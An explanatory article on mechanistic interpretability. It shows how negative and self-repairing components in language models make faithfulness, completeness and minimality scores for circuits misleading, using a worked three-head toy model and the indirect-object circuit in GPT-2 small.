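# Negative components, self-repair and misleading faithfulness scores for circuits in language models

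## How a circuit is isolated and scored

A circuit is a small part of a language model that researchers think carries out a particular task, such as choosing the right name to end a sentence. Finding circuits is part of mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by how its internal parts work. To check a proposed circuit, researchers switch off everything else in the model and measure how much of the performance on the task remains. They usually report this as a share of the full model's performance, called faithfulness, and treat a figure near 100 percent as a sign that they have found the right parts. That conclusion is unreliable because some components push the model away from the right answer, and others do little until researchers remove another component, then take over its work.

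### Components and the running sum

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every token in its vocabulary on how well it fits as the next token. A fixed formula called the softmax converts these scores, called logits, into probabilities. Almost all current language models are transformers, which keep a vector (a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers) for each token in the text. The vector begins as an encoding of that token and changes from layer to layer.

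Attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers make the changes. An attention head moves information from one position in the text to a later one. For example, a head at the end of a sentence can copy a name from the beginning. An MLP layer computes on each position separately. GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model that circuit researchers have studied heavily, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads in each. Papers name a head by its layer and its number within that layer, both counted from zero, so 10.7 is head 7 in layer 10.

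The important fact for scoring is that each component computes an output from the current vector and adds it to the vector, rather than overwriting it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream and shows that an attention layer's output is the sum of its heads' separate outputs. After the last layer, the total is rescaled by a normalization step, and a final matrix then computes the logits from it. Apart from that rescaling, each logit is therefore also a sum, with one term for the original token and one for each component. A component's term is its direct effect on the answer, and it can be negative.

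This additivity is limited, because later components take the running sum as their input. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, an undated note, shows that the total is an exact sum of contributions, but that a change at one layer may alter every later contribution through functions with no simple form. Removing a head therefore takes away its own term and also alters the terms of later components, which may make the loss larger or smaller than the head's direct effect.

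### The logit difference

The prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) named this task indirect object identification and proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads for it in GPT-2 small. The paper mainly measures performance by the logit difference, m, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one, averaged over many such prompts. For the full model, m is 3.56. On a single prompt, a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

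One reason to use the logit difference rather than the probability of the right answer is that it suits a model whose components' outputs are added together. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) points out that a component can easily add a fixed amount to the logit difference, whereas adding 2 to a logit may raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Subtraction also cancels whatever the two names' logits share. A head that raises the logit of every name equally therefore has no effect on the difference, which is appropriate because it does not help the model pick one name over the other.

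Probability is also a poor measure of opposing components because it cannot fall below zero. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, ran GPT-2 small on altered prompts that left the name that was correct in the original prompts with a probability of only 0.03, then restored the heads' original outputs one at a time. Restoring a harmful head could lower that probability by at most 0.03. Head 11.10, which works strongly against the correct name, was detected using the logit difference but not using probability.

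The logit difference can also mislead, because it rises both when the right name's logit increases and when the wrong name's logit decreases. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that an intervention that merely damages the model and flattens its predictions can therefore look like an improvement.

### Switching off the rest of the model

Researchers describe a model as a graph whose nodes are its components. Depending on the study, these are heads and MLP layers, single neurons, or finer units. An edge represents the influence of one component's output on another's input. Because every component adds to the same running sum, edges also link non-adjacent layers. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) counts about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small. A circuit C is a subset of the nodes and edges of the full model M.

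Researchers test the circuit C by ablation. They run the model on a task prompt but replace the output of every component outside C with a value that carries no information about that prompt. They can use several kinds of replacement value, which preserve different aspects of the components' normal output.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with a vector of zeros. This also removes any constant amount that the component adds on every prompt, which later components may depend on. Wang and colleagues suspected that this made their zero-ablation results noisy.

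Mean ablation replaces the component's output with its average over a set of prompts. This removes information that varies across the prompts and keeps what is constant. For example, the average may still encode that a name should come next, but no longer which name. The result therefore depends on the choice of prompts. Wang and colleagues averaged over prompts with three different names because one name always occurs twice in the task prompts, and averaging over those would have preserved the information that a name is repeated.

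Resample ablation replaces a component's output with its output on one other prompt. This preserves whatever the two prompts have in common, but it also brings in details of the other prompt. If that prompt's right answer is "John", the ablated components now push towards "John". *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses resampling to push a model towards the opposite answer and test whether the circuit still favours the original answer.

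These differences can change which circuit is correct. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) examined a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which outputs at each position the proportion of tokens so far that are "x". Its one working attention head uses only the token positions from the input. These positions are the same on every prompt, so resampling preserves them and the circuit can omit the edge from the input to the head. Zero ablation removes the position information, so the circuit must include that edge.

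Nobody has settled which replacement value is best. Conmy and colleagues prefer resampling, citing the objection that zeros and averages force the model into states it would never reach by itself. But resampling may be too lenient. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that in early experiments resampling made good scores much easier to get but led to circuits that its researchers found unsatisfying, and they used mean ablation instead.

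Researchers must also choose whether to ablate nodes or edges. Ablating a node changes its output for every later component, while ablating an edge changes that output for only one. A node-level test therefore leaves the circuit's heads connected in every possible way, including through connections that are not part of the proposed explanation. In an edge-level test, only the listed connections carry information from the current prompt. For instance, a head might keep its direct route to the logits but lose its influence on a later head. The same circuit can score quite differently in the two tests, as Miller and colleagues found for the indirect-object circuit.

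### Faithfulness

The usual score compares the circuit with two reference points, the full model M and the empty circuit ∅, which is the model with every component ablated:

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

This is the form of normalized faithfulness that Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) used in *Sparse Feature Circuits* and that Mueller and colleagues adopted. A score of 0 means that the circuit does no better than the empty circuit, and a score of 1 means that it reaches the same logit difference as the full model. Because m is an average, a circuit can score 1 without matching the full model on any single prompt.

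The zero point, m(∅), depends on the type of ablation. Marks and colleagues describe m(∅) under mean ablation as the model's "prior" performance, meaning how it performs with information about the task but not about the specific prompt. Resampling activations from prompts whose correct answer is the original prompt's wrong name tends to make the empty circuit favour that name, and m(∅) is then negative.

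The score f can fall below 0 or rise above 1, because m(C) need not lie between the values for the empty circuit and the full model. As Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) state in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, the score exceeds 1 when the circuit outperforms the full model and drops below 0 when it does worse than the empty circuit. A circuit they found for addition scored −0.17 when they tested it on recalling which object is in which box. Scores above 1 are more of a problem because they look like success. They arise easily in a sum with negative terms, because leaving those terms out raises the total. *Sparse Transformer* (2026), which measures faithfulness by the probability of the target token, gives the same explanation for circuits made of single neurons. Its score can exceed 1 when the neurons outside the circuit suppress the answer on balance, and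 it averaged 1.01 with 20 neurons per circuit.

A little algebra shows how large an overshoot can get:

f(C) − 1 = (m(C) − m(M)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

A circuit's score differs from a perfect 1 by the gap between the circuit and the full model, divided by the full model's advantage over the empty circuit. If a circuit exceeds the full model by 1, it scores 1.25 when that advantage is 4, but the same gap gives a score of 6 when the advantage is only 0.2.

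Some studies leave the empty circuit out of the faithfulness score. Wang and colleagues used the absolute gap between the full model and the circuit, |F(M) − F(C)|, where F is the average logit difference. For their circuit, the gap was 0.46 out of 3.56. They also reported that the circuit reached 87 percent of the full model's performance, which is the ratio F(C)/F(M). The table compares the measures using made-up scores of 4 for the full model and 1 for the empty circuit.

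| Logit difference of the circuit | Normalized faithfulness | Simple ratio | Absolute gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −33% | 0% | 4 |
| 1 (equal to the empty circuit) | 0% | 25% | 3 |
| 3 | 67% | 75% | 1 |
| 4 (equal to the full model) | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 5 | 133% | 125% | 1 |

The simple ratio gives the empty circuit 25 percent, and in general it agrees with normalized faithfulness only if the empty circuit scores zero. The absolute gap treats 3 and 5 as equally bad, which is sensible if the aim is to match the model, but it doesn't show whether the circuit fell short or overshot. Conmy and colleagues compare the entire output distributions of circuit and model by their KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and positive otherwise, so an overshoot counts as an error. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, KL divergence also picks up a lot of variation unrelated to the task,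 and they describe the problem negative components cause for judging circuits as unsolved.

### Completeness and minimality

A faithful circuit may still be only part of the story. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model with two identical paths, C₁ and C₂, either of which is enough to produce the answer. C₁ alone is perfectly faithful, and yet an explanation that omits C₂ misses half of what the model does. They therefore add a requirement of completeness:

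for every subset K of C, |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| is small.

Here C \ K is the circuit with the components in K also ablated, and M \ K is the full model with only those components ablated. The circuit and the model should still perform alike when the same components are ablated in both. C₁ fails this test when K is all of C₁, because the circuit is then empty while the model can still use C₂.

Checking every subset is impractical, since even 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tested random subsets, whole groups of heads with the same function, and subsets built by a greedy search to maximize the gap. Later work often uses a single test, removing the entire circuit and measuring what the remainder can do. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) uses this method because testing too few subsets can give unreliable results. Marks and colleagues and *Language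 Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) apply the faithfulness formula to the remainder, so a perfect circuit has a completeness of 0.

That single check corresponds to K = C, and it can fail to reveal a missing head. Suppose a head outside the circuit takes over when certain circuit heads fail, but only if it receives a signal from other circuit heads. Removing the whole circuit also removes that signal. The rest of the model then performs badly, so the circuit looks complete even though it lacks that head.

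Minimality guards against the opposite fault, a circuit padded with components that do nothing:

for every component v in C, there is some subset K of C without v for which |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| is large.

Minimality requires each component to make a clear difference when researchers remove it, sometimes only after they have removed others. The two-path model shows why the extra removal is needed. In the circuit that contains both C₁ and C₂, removing a component of C₁ changes nothing, because C₂ still supplies the answer. Once C₂ is removed, the circuit can't produce the answer without that component. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses the term less strictly, to mean the fraction of the model's edges that the circuit contains.

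Leaving a negative component out of a circuit raises the circuit's logit difference, so faithfulness can reach or exceed 1 while helpful components are still missing. The omission can also narrow or widen the gaps in the completeness and minimality tests, depending on which opposing components remain. A compensating component adds little until other components are removed, so a circuit without it can be faithful and fail completeness only for the sets K whose removal activates it. When the circuit includes a compensating component, the components it replaces can look unnecessary unless the minimality test removes it first.

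## A three-head model whose scores can be computed by hand

Suppose that the components of a model have no influence on one another. Each component then adds a fixed amount, its contribution, to the logit difference, and ablation removes exactly that amount. The circuit's logit difference is m(∅) plus the contributions it keeps, and the full model's is m(∅) plus all of them. Putting both into the formula for normalized faithfulness gives

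f(C) = 1 − (sum of omitted contributions) / (sum of all contributions)

If the total is positive, the score exceeds 100 percent exactly when the omitted contributions sum to less than zero. Suppose three components contribute 4, 1 and −1, for a total of 4. A circuit that omits only the −1 scores 125 percent. A circuit that omits both the 1 and the −1 scores 100 percent, although it lacks a helpful component and a harmful one. In the additive case, a score of 100 percent shows only that the omitted contributions sum to zero.

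The formula also predicts that if researchers add components to a circuit in order of contribution, largest first, the score rises until every positive component has been added. It then falls back to exactly 1 as the negative ones are added. This happens in any additive model with a negative component and a positive total. If the positive contributions total 10 and the negative ones total −9, the score peaks at 10, or 1,000 percent.

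Real circuits show both effects. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied off-by-one addition, in which every example sum in the prompt is one too high. The first circuit had a faithfulness of 78.4 percent, so the researchers tested the effect of adding each remaining head. Six heads each raised the score by more than 1.5 points, and one lowered it by more than 1.5 points. Adding the six helpful heads together raised the score to 89 percent, but adding the seventh as well lowered it to 82 percent. The seventh head's attention pattern resembles that of heads already in the circuit, so it is probably part of the mechanism, and the 89 percent score is partly due to leaving it out.

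*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports an example of overshoot. A circuit of 79 heads kept about 60 percent of the full model's margin on the task, while the final circuit of 189 heads did better than the full model. Removing the remaining late heads helped because, on balance, they worked against the answer. The paper also warns that splitting a model's answer exactly into contributions is only an accounting identity and doesn't test faithfulness. The contributions can change under ablation.

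### The eight circuits

An invented model with three heads is enough to show what such changes do to the scores:

- P, the main head, writes 3 to the logit difference.
- B, a backup head, writes 2 if P is ablated and nothing otherwise.
- N, a negative head, writes minus one third of whatever P and B write together.

An ablated head writes 0, so the empty circuit scores 0. In the full model, P writes 3, B writes 0 and N writes −1, so the score is 2. A transformer could work like this if B were in a later layer than P, and N in a later layer than both. Wang and colleagues found main, backup and negative heads in GPT-2 small, although real heads are much less tidy.

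One formula covers every circuit. Let p, b and n be 1 for a head that the circuit keeps and 0 for a head that it omits:

m = (3p + 2b(1 − p)) × (1 − n/3)

The table lists all eight circuits. The last column shows what the additive formula would predict from the heads' outputs in the full model, which are 3, 0 and −1.

| Circuit | P writes | B writes | N writes | Logit difference | Normalized faithfulness | Additive prediction |
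|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | – | – | – | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| {P} | 3 | – | – | 3 | 150% | 150% |
| {B} | – | 2 | – | 2 | 100% | 0% |
| {N} | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0% | −50% |
| {P, B} | 3 | 0 | – | 3 | 150% | 150% |
| {P, N} | 3 | – | −1 | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| {B, N} | – | 2 | −2/3 | 4/3 | 67% | −50% |
| {P, B, N} (full model) | 3 | 0 | −1 | 2 | 100% | 100% |

The additive prediction is correct for every circuit that contains P, because B and N then behave as they do in the full model. Among circuits without P, it is correct only for the empty circuit.

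P alone scores 150 percent. Adding N lowers the score to 100 percent, even though {P, N} contains exactly the two heads that are active in the full model. Someone looking for the highest score would leave N out. Adding N to {B} also lowers the score, from 100 to 67 percent, which makes the larger circuit look like a failure.

The oddest result is {B}, which scores 100 percent although its only head writes nothing in the full model. Isolating B means ablating P, which switches B on, and ablating N, which would otherwise oppose B. B therefore only has to write 2, the amount left in the full model after N offsets part of P's 3. The match is exact because of the numbers chosen, but the circuit would still score 90 percent if B wrote 1.8.

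### Ablating the main head

P's direct effect in the full model is 3, but ablating P lowers the logit difference from 2 to 4/3, a drop of only 2/3. Self-repair accounts for the other 7/3. B supplies 2 of it by switching on, and N supplies the remaining 1/3 because its output shrinks from −1 to −2/3 when there is less for it to oppose.

N's share is easy to overlook because N never pushes towards the right answer. Its share can also be larger than 1/3. Without a backup head, ablating P would raise N's output from −1 to 0, so N alone would offset 1 of the 3 lost. With B present, N also opposes B's output, so the two kinds of self-repair partly counteract each other.

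This makes single ablations a poor guide to which heads matter. In the full model, ablating N changes the logit difference by 1, ablating P changes it by 2/3 and ablating B changes nothing. Ranking the heads by size of effect would put N first, although P supplies the entire answer. The sign of N's change shows that N works against the answer, but none of the three results shows that B could contribute 2.

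### Completeness and minimality

The circuit {P, N} matches the full model perfectly when nothing else is removed. To be complete, it must also match the full model when we ablate the same heads K in both.

| K | Circuit {P, N} without K | Full model without K | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| {P} | 0 | 4/3 | 4/3 |
| {N} | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| {P, N} | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The circuit fails at K = {P}. Removing P leaves the circuit with only N, which writes nothing when it has nothing to oppose, while the full model still has B. The gap is even larger when K is the whole circuit, because N is no longer there to reduce B's output. The common shortcut of removing the entire circuit and measuring the remainder would therefore detect the missing backup head.

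The shortcut does not detect a missing negative head. Removing {P, B} from the full model leaves only N, which scores 0, so {P, B} looks perfectly complete even though it lacks N, which changes the model's output by a third. The full completeness test catches the omission because {P, B} scores 3 and the full model scores 2 before anything else is removed.

*An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, a post by Niels and Iván from a research training programme in the winter of 2023–24, is a close precedent for these calculations. They worked through several toy models, including one with a backup node, and pointed out that completeness with K empty is the faithfulness test. A circuit can therefore count as incomplete because it contains a harmful component, and removing that component can make it complete. They also noted that a complete circuit must include every backup head, and that this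 requirement is debatable.

Which side is right depends on what the circuit is for. {P, N} fully describes what the three-head model does on an ordinary prompt, but it is badly wrong about what an intervention would do. It implies that ablating P would destroy the model's ability to do the task, when the model would keep two thirds of its logit difference.

The minimality test can similarly miss a head's contribution if researchers apply it too narrowly. In the circuit that contains all three heads, removing B with K empty changes nothing, because B is inactive while P is present. With K = {P}, so that P is already gone, removing B lowers the logit difference from 4/3 to 0. B passes the test that Wang and colleagues defined, which needs only one K that reveals an effect, but a researcher who removed only one head at a time from the full circuit would discard B.

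### What counts as the smallest circuit

Another approach is to fix a pass-or-fail test for faithfulness and ask how far a circuit can shrink without failing. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four kinds of minimal circuit, from weakest to strongest, all of which must pass the test.

- In a quasi-minimal circuit, there is at least one component whose removal makes the circuit fail.
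- In a locally minimal circuit, removing any single component makes it fail.
- In a subset-minimal circuit, removing any set of components makes it fail.
- A cardinally minimal circuit has the fewest components of any circuit that passes.

Suppose a circuit in the three-head model passes if its score is between 90 and 110 percent. Then {B}, {P, N} and the full model all pass. The full model is the only complete circuit, but it meets only the weakest minimality standard, quasi-minimality, because removing P or N makes it fail but removing B does not. {P, N} is locally minimal and subset-minimal. Only {B} meets the strongest standard, cardinal minimality, because no smaller circuit passes, even though B is inactive in the full model.

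The difference between locally minimal and subset-minimal also comes from components that oppose each other. Hadad and colleagues use a network that computes u − v + w, where all three terms equal the input x when x is between 0 and 1, so the output is x. Removing any one term changes the output, so the whole network is locally minimal. But u and v cancel, so w alone gives the right output.

Niels and Iván found that such a pair can also pass the tests of Wang and colleagues. In their example, node A does the whole task, while two other nodes always write +1 and −1 respectively. The circuit with all three nodes is faithful, complete and minimal, and so is A by itself. If researchers treat the +1 and −1 nodes as one component, the larger circuit is no longer minimal, because removing that component has no effect. So whether the circuit counts as minimal depends on how finely they divide the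 model.

They conclude that minimality tests should remove sets of nodes as well as single ones. This would fix their example, but it can give misleading results when there are backup heads. In the three-head model, removing P and N together leaves {B}, which scores 100 percent. A test on sets would therefore count the two active heads as unnecessary.

### How the search affects the result

Many methods for finding circuits start with the full model and go through its components one at a time, discarding each one if the rest still passes. The method of Conmy and colleagues works roughly this way. With the 90-to-110 percent test, this greedy search can discard only B, so it ends at {P, N} whatever order it checks the heads in.

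If the test requires only a score of at least 90 percent, so that overshoot counts as success, the search discards N in every order. It ends at {P}, which scores 150 percent, in five of the six possible orders, and at {B} when the order is N, P, B. Whether the test penalizes overshoot therefore determines whether the negative head appears in the circuit.

Hadad and colleagues prove that a greedy search always finds a subset-minimal circuit if the faithfulness test is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a circuit that passes never makes it fail. Negative heads break this condition. The circuit {B} passes both versions of the test, {B, N} fails both, and the full model passes both.

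Their method for finding the smallest faithful circuit relies on the same condition. It collects sets of components whose removal makes the full model fail the test, then finds the smallest circuit that shares at least one component with each set. If the test is monotonic, that circuit is cardinally minimal, meaning that no circuit with fewer components passes. In the three-head model, under the 90-to-110 percent test, removing P alone or N alone causes failure, so the method returns {P, N}. This is not the smallest faithful circuit, because {B} passes with one head, but {P, N} still describes the model better than {B} does.

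Their remedy is a stricter test, in which the circuit has to match the model across whole ranges of inputs and of replacement values for the ablated components. The test is monotonic under certain conditions, and it guards against results that depend on one arbitrary replacement value. On a digit classifier with 31 neurons, only 58 percent of the circuits they found with zero ablation stayed faithful across a range of replacement values. But finding a circuit guaranteed to stay faithful across such a range took about 12 minutes on this tiny network, compared with a fraction of a second for zero ablation. Current verification tools can't handle state-of-the-art models.

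Computational difficulty is a more basic obstacle to finding the smallest circuit. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proves that finding a faithful circuit below a given size is NP-hard for multilayer perceptrons, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently in every case. A quasi-minimal circuit is much easier to find, because binary search needs a number of faithfulness tests that grows only logarithmically with the number of components. Adolfi and colleagues argue that methods that remove one component at a time are well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, and that this helps explain why published circuits often contain parts that seem unnecessary. Some of those parts may be unnecessary, but B would also seem unnecessary in the full three-head model, and deleting it would leave a circuit that wrongly predicts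 total failure when P is ablated.

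## The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

Each head in the three-head model has a counterpart in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They found heads that copy the right name to the output, heads that make that name less likely, and heads that start copying it when the usual copying heads are removed. Their three tests of this circuit gave mixed results.

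### The task and the 26 heads

Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 sentence templates, which they filled with common first names, places and objects, using both orders of the two names. Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3 percent of the time, and the right name's average probability was 49 percent. A simple rule solves every prompt: find the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the one that remains. The researchers claim that 26 of the model's 144 heads carry out this rule, and sort those heads into seven classes.

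| Class | Heads | Role on the example prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Pass information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Signal at the second "John" that the name has occurred before |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Signal the same repetition, using the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Steer the name movers' attention away from "John" |
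| Name mover heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to "Mary" and push against it |
| Backup name mover heads | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Raise the logit difference when the name movers are missing |

The table omits the MLP layers because the researchers didn't ablate any of them when they tested the circuit. The tested circuit is therefore 26 heads plus every MLP layer. Ablating all the MLP layers except the first lowered the logit difference to −1.1, which means the model gave the wrong name a higher logit than the correct one.

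### Finding the name movers and negative heads

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output using a technique they called path patching, which measures the effect of one route through the model while holding the other routes fixed. To find a head's direct effect on the logits, they first ran the model on a task prompt and on the same sentence with three unrelated names, and stored every head's output from both runs. They then ran the task prompt again, replacing the tested head's output with its output from the three-name sentence and holding every other head at its original output. The MLP layers were not held fixed and could change in response, so a direct effect in this study includes whatever the head contributes through later MLP layers.

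If the logit difference falls in the final run, the head was increasing it, and if it rises, the head was reducing it. Only a few heads, all in the last layers, had much effect. Patching 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 caused a large drop, and patching 10.7 or 11.10 caused a large rise.

On average, the three name mover heads gave 59 percent of their attention to the right name, and the more attention they gave a name, the more they raised its logit. The researchers also calculated what each head would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest logits more than 95 percent of the time for the name movers, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. The two negative heads also attended to the right name, but they lowered its logit. When the researchers flipped the sign of each head's output and repeated the calculation, the name was among the top five 98 percent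 of the time for the negative heads, compared with 12 percent for an average head.

Wang and colleagues speculated that the negative heads, which oppose the model's correct answer, are a form of hedging. Training penalizes a model more heavily the less probability it gave the actual next token, so a confident mistake brings a very large penalty. A head that lowers confidence increases the penalty slightly when the model is right and reduces it by more when the model is wrong. The paper also found that the negative heads oppose the correct next token on repeated sequences of random tokens, where there are no people to identify. Later evidence broadly supports the hedging explanation. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) found that head 10.7 mainly suppresses tokens that the model is about to copy from earlier in the text, which makes the model's probabilities more accurate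 overall.

Path patching can also target the input of a later head. Wang and colleagues used it on the name movers' queries, the vectors that determine where a head attends, and found the four S-inhibition heads. These heads carry one signal for which name is repeated and another for where it first appeared. The position signal matters more, since reversing it lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, while reversing the identity signal lowered it only to 1.77. Tracing further back, they found the duplicate token and induction heads, and then the previous token heads.

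One prediction from this account doesn't depend on any circuit score. If the model finds the answer by selecting the name that isn't repeated, repeating the right name should cause more errors. When the researchers added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" to the prompt, the logit difference fell to 1.23, and the model gave the wrong name a higher logit 23 percent of the time. A control sentence that repeated the wrong name instead didn't hurt performance. These results support the account of how the model detects repetition, although the researchers concede that someone could have thought of adding such a sentence without knowing the circuit.

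### Removing the name movers

Most of the classes contain several heads with similar behaviour, so Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once to check whether they had missed any others. The model's logit difference fell by only 5 percent, even though the name movers had appeared to produce the answer.

When the researchers repeated the path patching on the model without its name movers, some heads that had contributed slightly to the answer were now its main source. The negative heads opposed the answer less than before, and 10.7 now supported it. These are the same two kinds of compensation as in the three-head model, where a backup head switches on and a negative head has less to oppose. The three-head model has no equivalent of 10.7's change of sign, because its negative head can at most stop opposing the answer. Whether "switching on" is the right description is disputed,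 and *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that on this task the opposition already exists in the intact model.

The paper classed eight heads as "backup name movers". These were the heads not in any other class whose direct effect exceeded 2 percent after the ablation, a cut-off that the paper calls arbitrary. Some S-inhibition heads also pushed towards the answer after the ablation, but they were excluded because they already had a class.

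The eight backup heads behave differently from one another. Four of them, 9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10, behave much like ordinary name movers. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to both names and copy both. Head 11.2 attends more to the first "John" and mainly copies that name. This should favour the wrong answer, yet removing the head damaged the circuit more than removing any other backup head. Head 9.7 attends to the second "John", and the paper is inconsistent about whether it copies that name or writes against it. "Backup" therefore describes the eight heads' effect on the score after one particular ablation, and they probably don't share a mechanism.

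The circuit's membership also changed between versions of the paper. A workshop abstract by Wang and colleagues counts 28 heads, and the *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for the interpretability library TransformerLens, notes that a revision added head 9.0 to the backups and dropped head 11.3. Wang and colleagues report that the exact choice of backups has little effect on the circuit's behavior. More recent work, such as *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), tries to recover backup heads automatically.

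The tutorial also repeats the experiment on a smaller scale, showing how much compensation a single ablation can cause. On eight prompts, the average logit difference was 3.55, and head 9.9 had a direct effect of 2.99. Setting the head's output to zero at the last position would have reduced the logit difference to 0.57 if nothing else had changed, but it fell only to 2.92. The head contributed about 3 directly, but removing it lowered the logit difference by only 0.63. This is very close to the result for the main head in the three-head model, where the corresponding values were 3 and 2/3.

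Two heads account for about three quarters of the 2.36 that the model recovered. The negative head 10.7 opposed the answer less, which added about 1, and the backup head 10.10 added about 0.8. The final normalization step rescaled every contribution by about 4 percent on average, which is too little to explain changes of this size. The exact split is only a rough estimate, because eight prompts is a small sample and zero ablation can disturb a model in ways that mean ablation doesn't.

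Wang and colleagues suspected that the compensation came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to rely on any one of them. They had not tested this, and Nanda listed it as an open question in *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation, though it may still have contributed in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues also suggest in a footnote that heads that look redundant on one narrow kind of sentence may do different things on other text, which would explain why training did not remove them.

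### Faithfulness and completeness

The 26-head circuit scored 87 percent on faithfulness, a shortfall of 0.46, in a node-level test, which is fairly lenient. Variengien, who co-wrote the paper, later retested the circuit with causal scrubbing, a stricter method, and recovered about 50 percent. Causal scrubbing resamples activations and keeps only specified paths.

The completeness tests removed the same set of heads, K, from the circuit and the model. The gaps between the two were small when K was a random subset of the circuit or a whole class of heads. At least for the name movers, this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers had found the backups by removing the name movers and had included them in the circuit for that reason. The circuit had therefore in effect been built to pass a test that removed the name movers again.

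A greedy search gave a much worse result. At each step, it sampled ten of the heads still in the circuit and added to K the one whose removal changed the circuit's score most. Some of the resulting sets produced gaps of up to 3.09, or 87 percent of the full model's logit difference. (The circuit's faithfulness is also 87 percent, but the two figures are unrelated.) Removing some small sets of heads therefore affects the circuit and the model so differently that the circuit is nearly useless for predicting the effect on the model. Larger gaps may exist, because the search selected heads by the change in the circuit's score rather than by the gap itself.

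The paper prints four of these sets, each with four to seven heads. They mix heads from different classes, and Wang and colleagues couldn't say what they had in common. All four do include at least one induction head and at least one previous token head, so the model might have other ways of detecting the repeated name, which the circuit leaves out. But four sets are too few to settle this, and three of them also contain the negative head 10.7.

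### Minimality

Every head passed the minimality test, meaning that for some choice of K, removing the head changed the circuit's logit difference by at least 1 percent of 3.56. The researchers chose K separately for each head. For most heads, K was the rest of the head's class, but for some they had to choose K more carefully to find an effect. The table shows some of the results.

| Head tested | Heads already removed (K) | Logit difference before | Logit difference after | Change |
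|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 (name mover) | None | 2.62 | 2.26 | −0.36 |
| 10.0 (name mover) | 9.9 | 2.26 | 1.91 | −0.35 |
| 9.6 (name mover) | 9.9, 10.0 | 1.91 | 2.11 | +0.20 |
| 10.7 (negative) | 11.10 | 3.13 | 4.07 | +0.94 |
| 11.10 (negative) | 10.7 | 3.27 | 4.07 | +0.80 |
| 5.9 (induction) | 10.7, 11.10 | 4.07 | 3.33 | −0.74 |
| 11.2 (backup) | Name movers and other backups | 1.37 | 0.95 | −0.42 |
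| 9.0 (backup) | Name movers and negative heads | 0.45 | 0.41 | −0.04 |

The intact circuit scores 2.62 in these figures, but a circuit that falls 0.46 short of 3.56 should score 3.10. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so comparisons within the table are safer than comparisons with other results.

Even so, the table contains an early case of overshoot. Removing both negative heads from the circuit raised its logit difference to 4.07, which is 114 percent of the full model's. The discrepancy is unlikely to have created this overshoot, because the table's figures, if wrong, seem to be too low. The negative heads also seem to act as backups for each other. Removing 11.10 from the intact circuit raised the logit difference by 0.51, but removing it after 10.7 raised it by 0.80. When only one negative head is removed, the other's compensation therefore seems to keep the score down.

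Removing head 9.6 improved the circuit, even though path patching had identified it as one of the three heads that were the source of the answer. A plausible reason, which the paper doesn't discuss, is that by then the later heads were compensating for more than 9.6 had contributed. The head still passed because the test uses the absolute size of the change and ignores its direction. Passing therefore shows only that a head has some effect in some damaged version of the circuit, not that it helps. For the backups 9.0 and 11.9, the effect was only 0.04.

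### A simpler circuit with a better score

Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit of 13 heads: the three name movers, the four S-inhibition heads, two induction heads, two duplicate token heads and the two previous token heads. It leaves out every negative head and every backup. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, compared with 0.46 for the main circuit of 26 heads. Wang and colleagues call the two results comparable, but if the scores are taken at face value, adding 13 heads that the researchers had good reason to include made the match more than four times worse.

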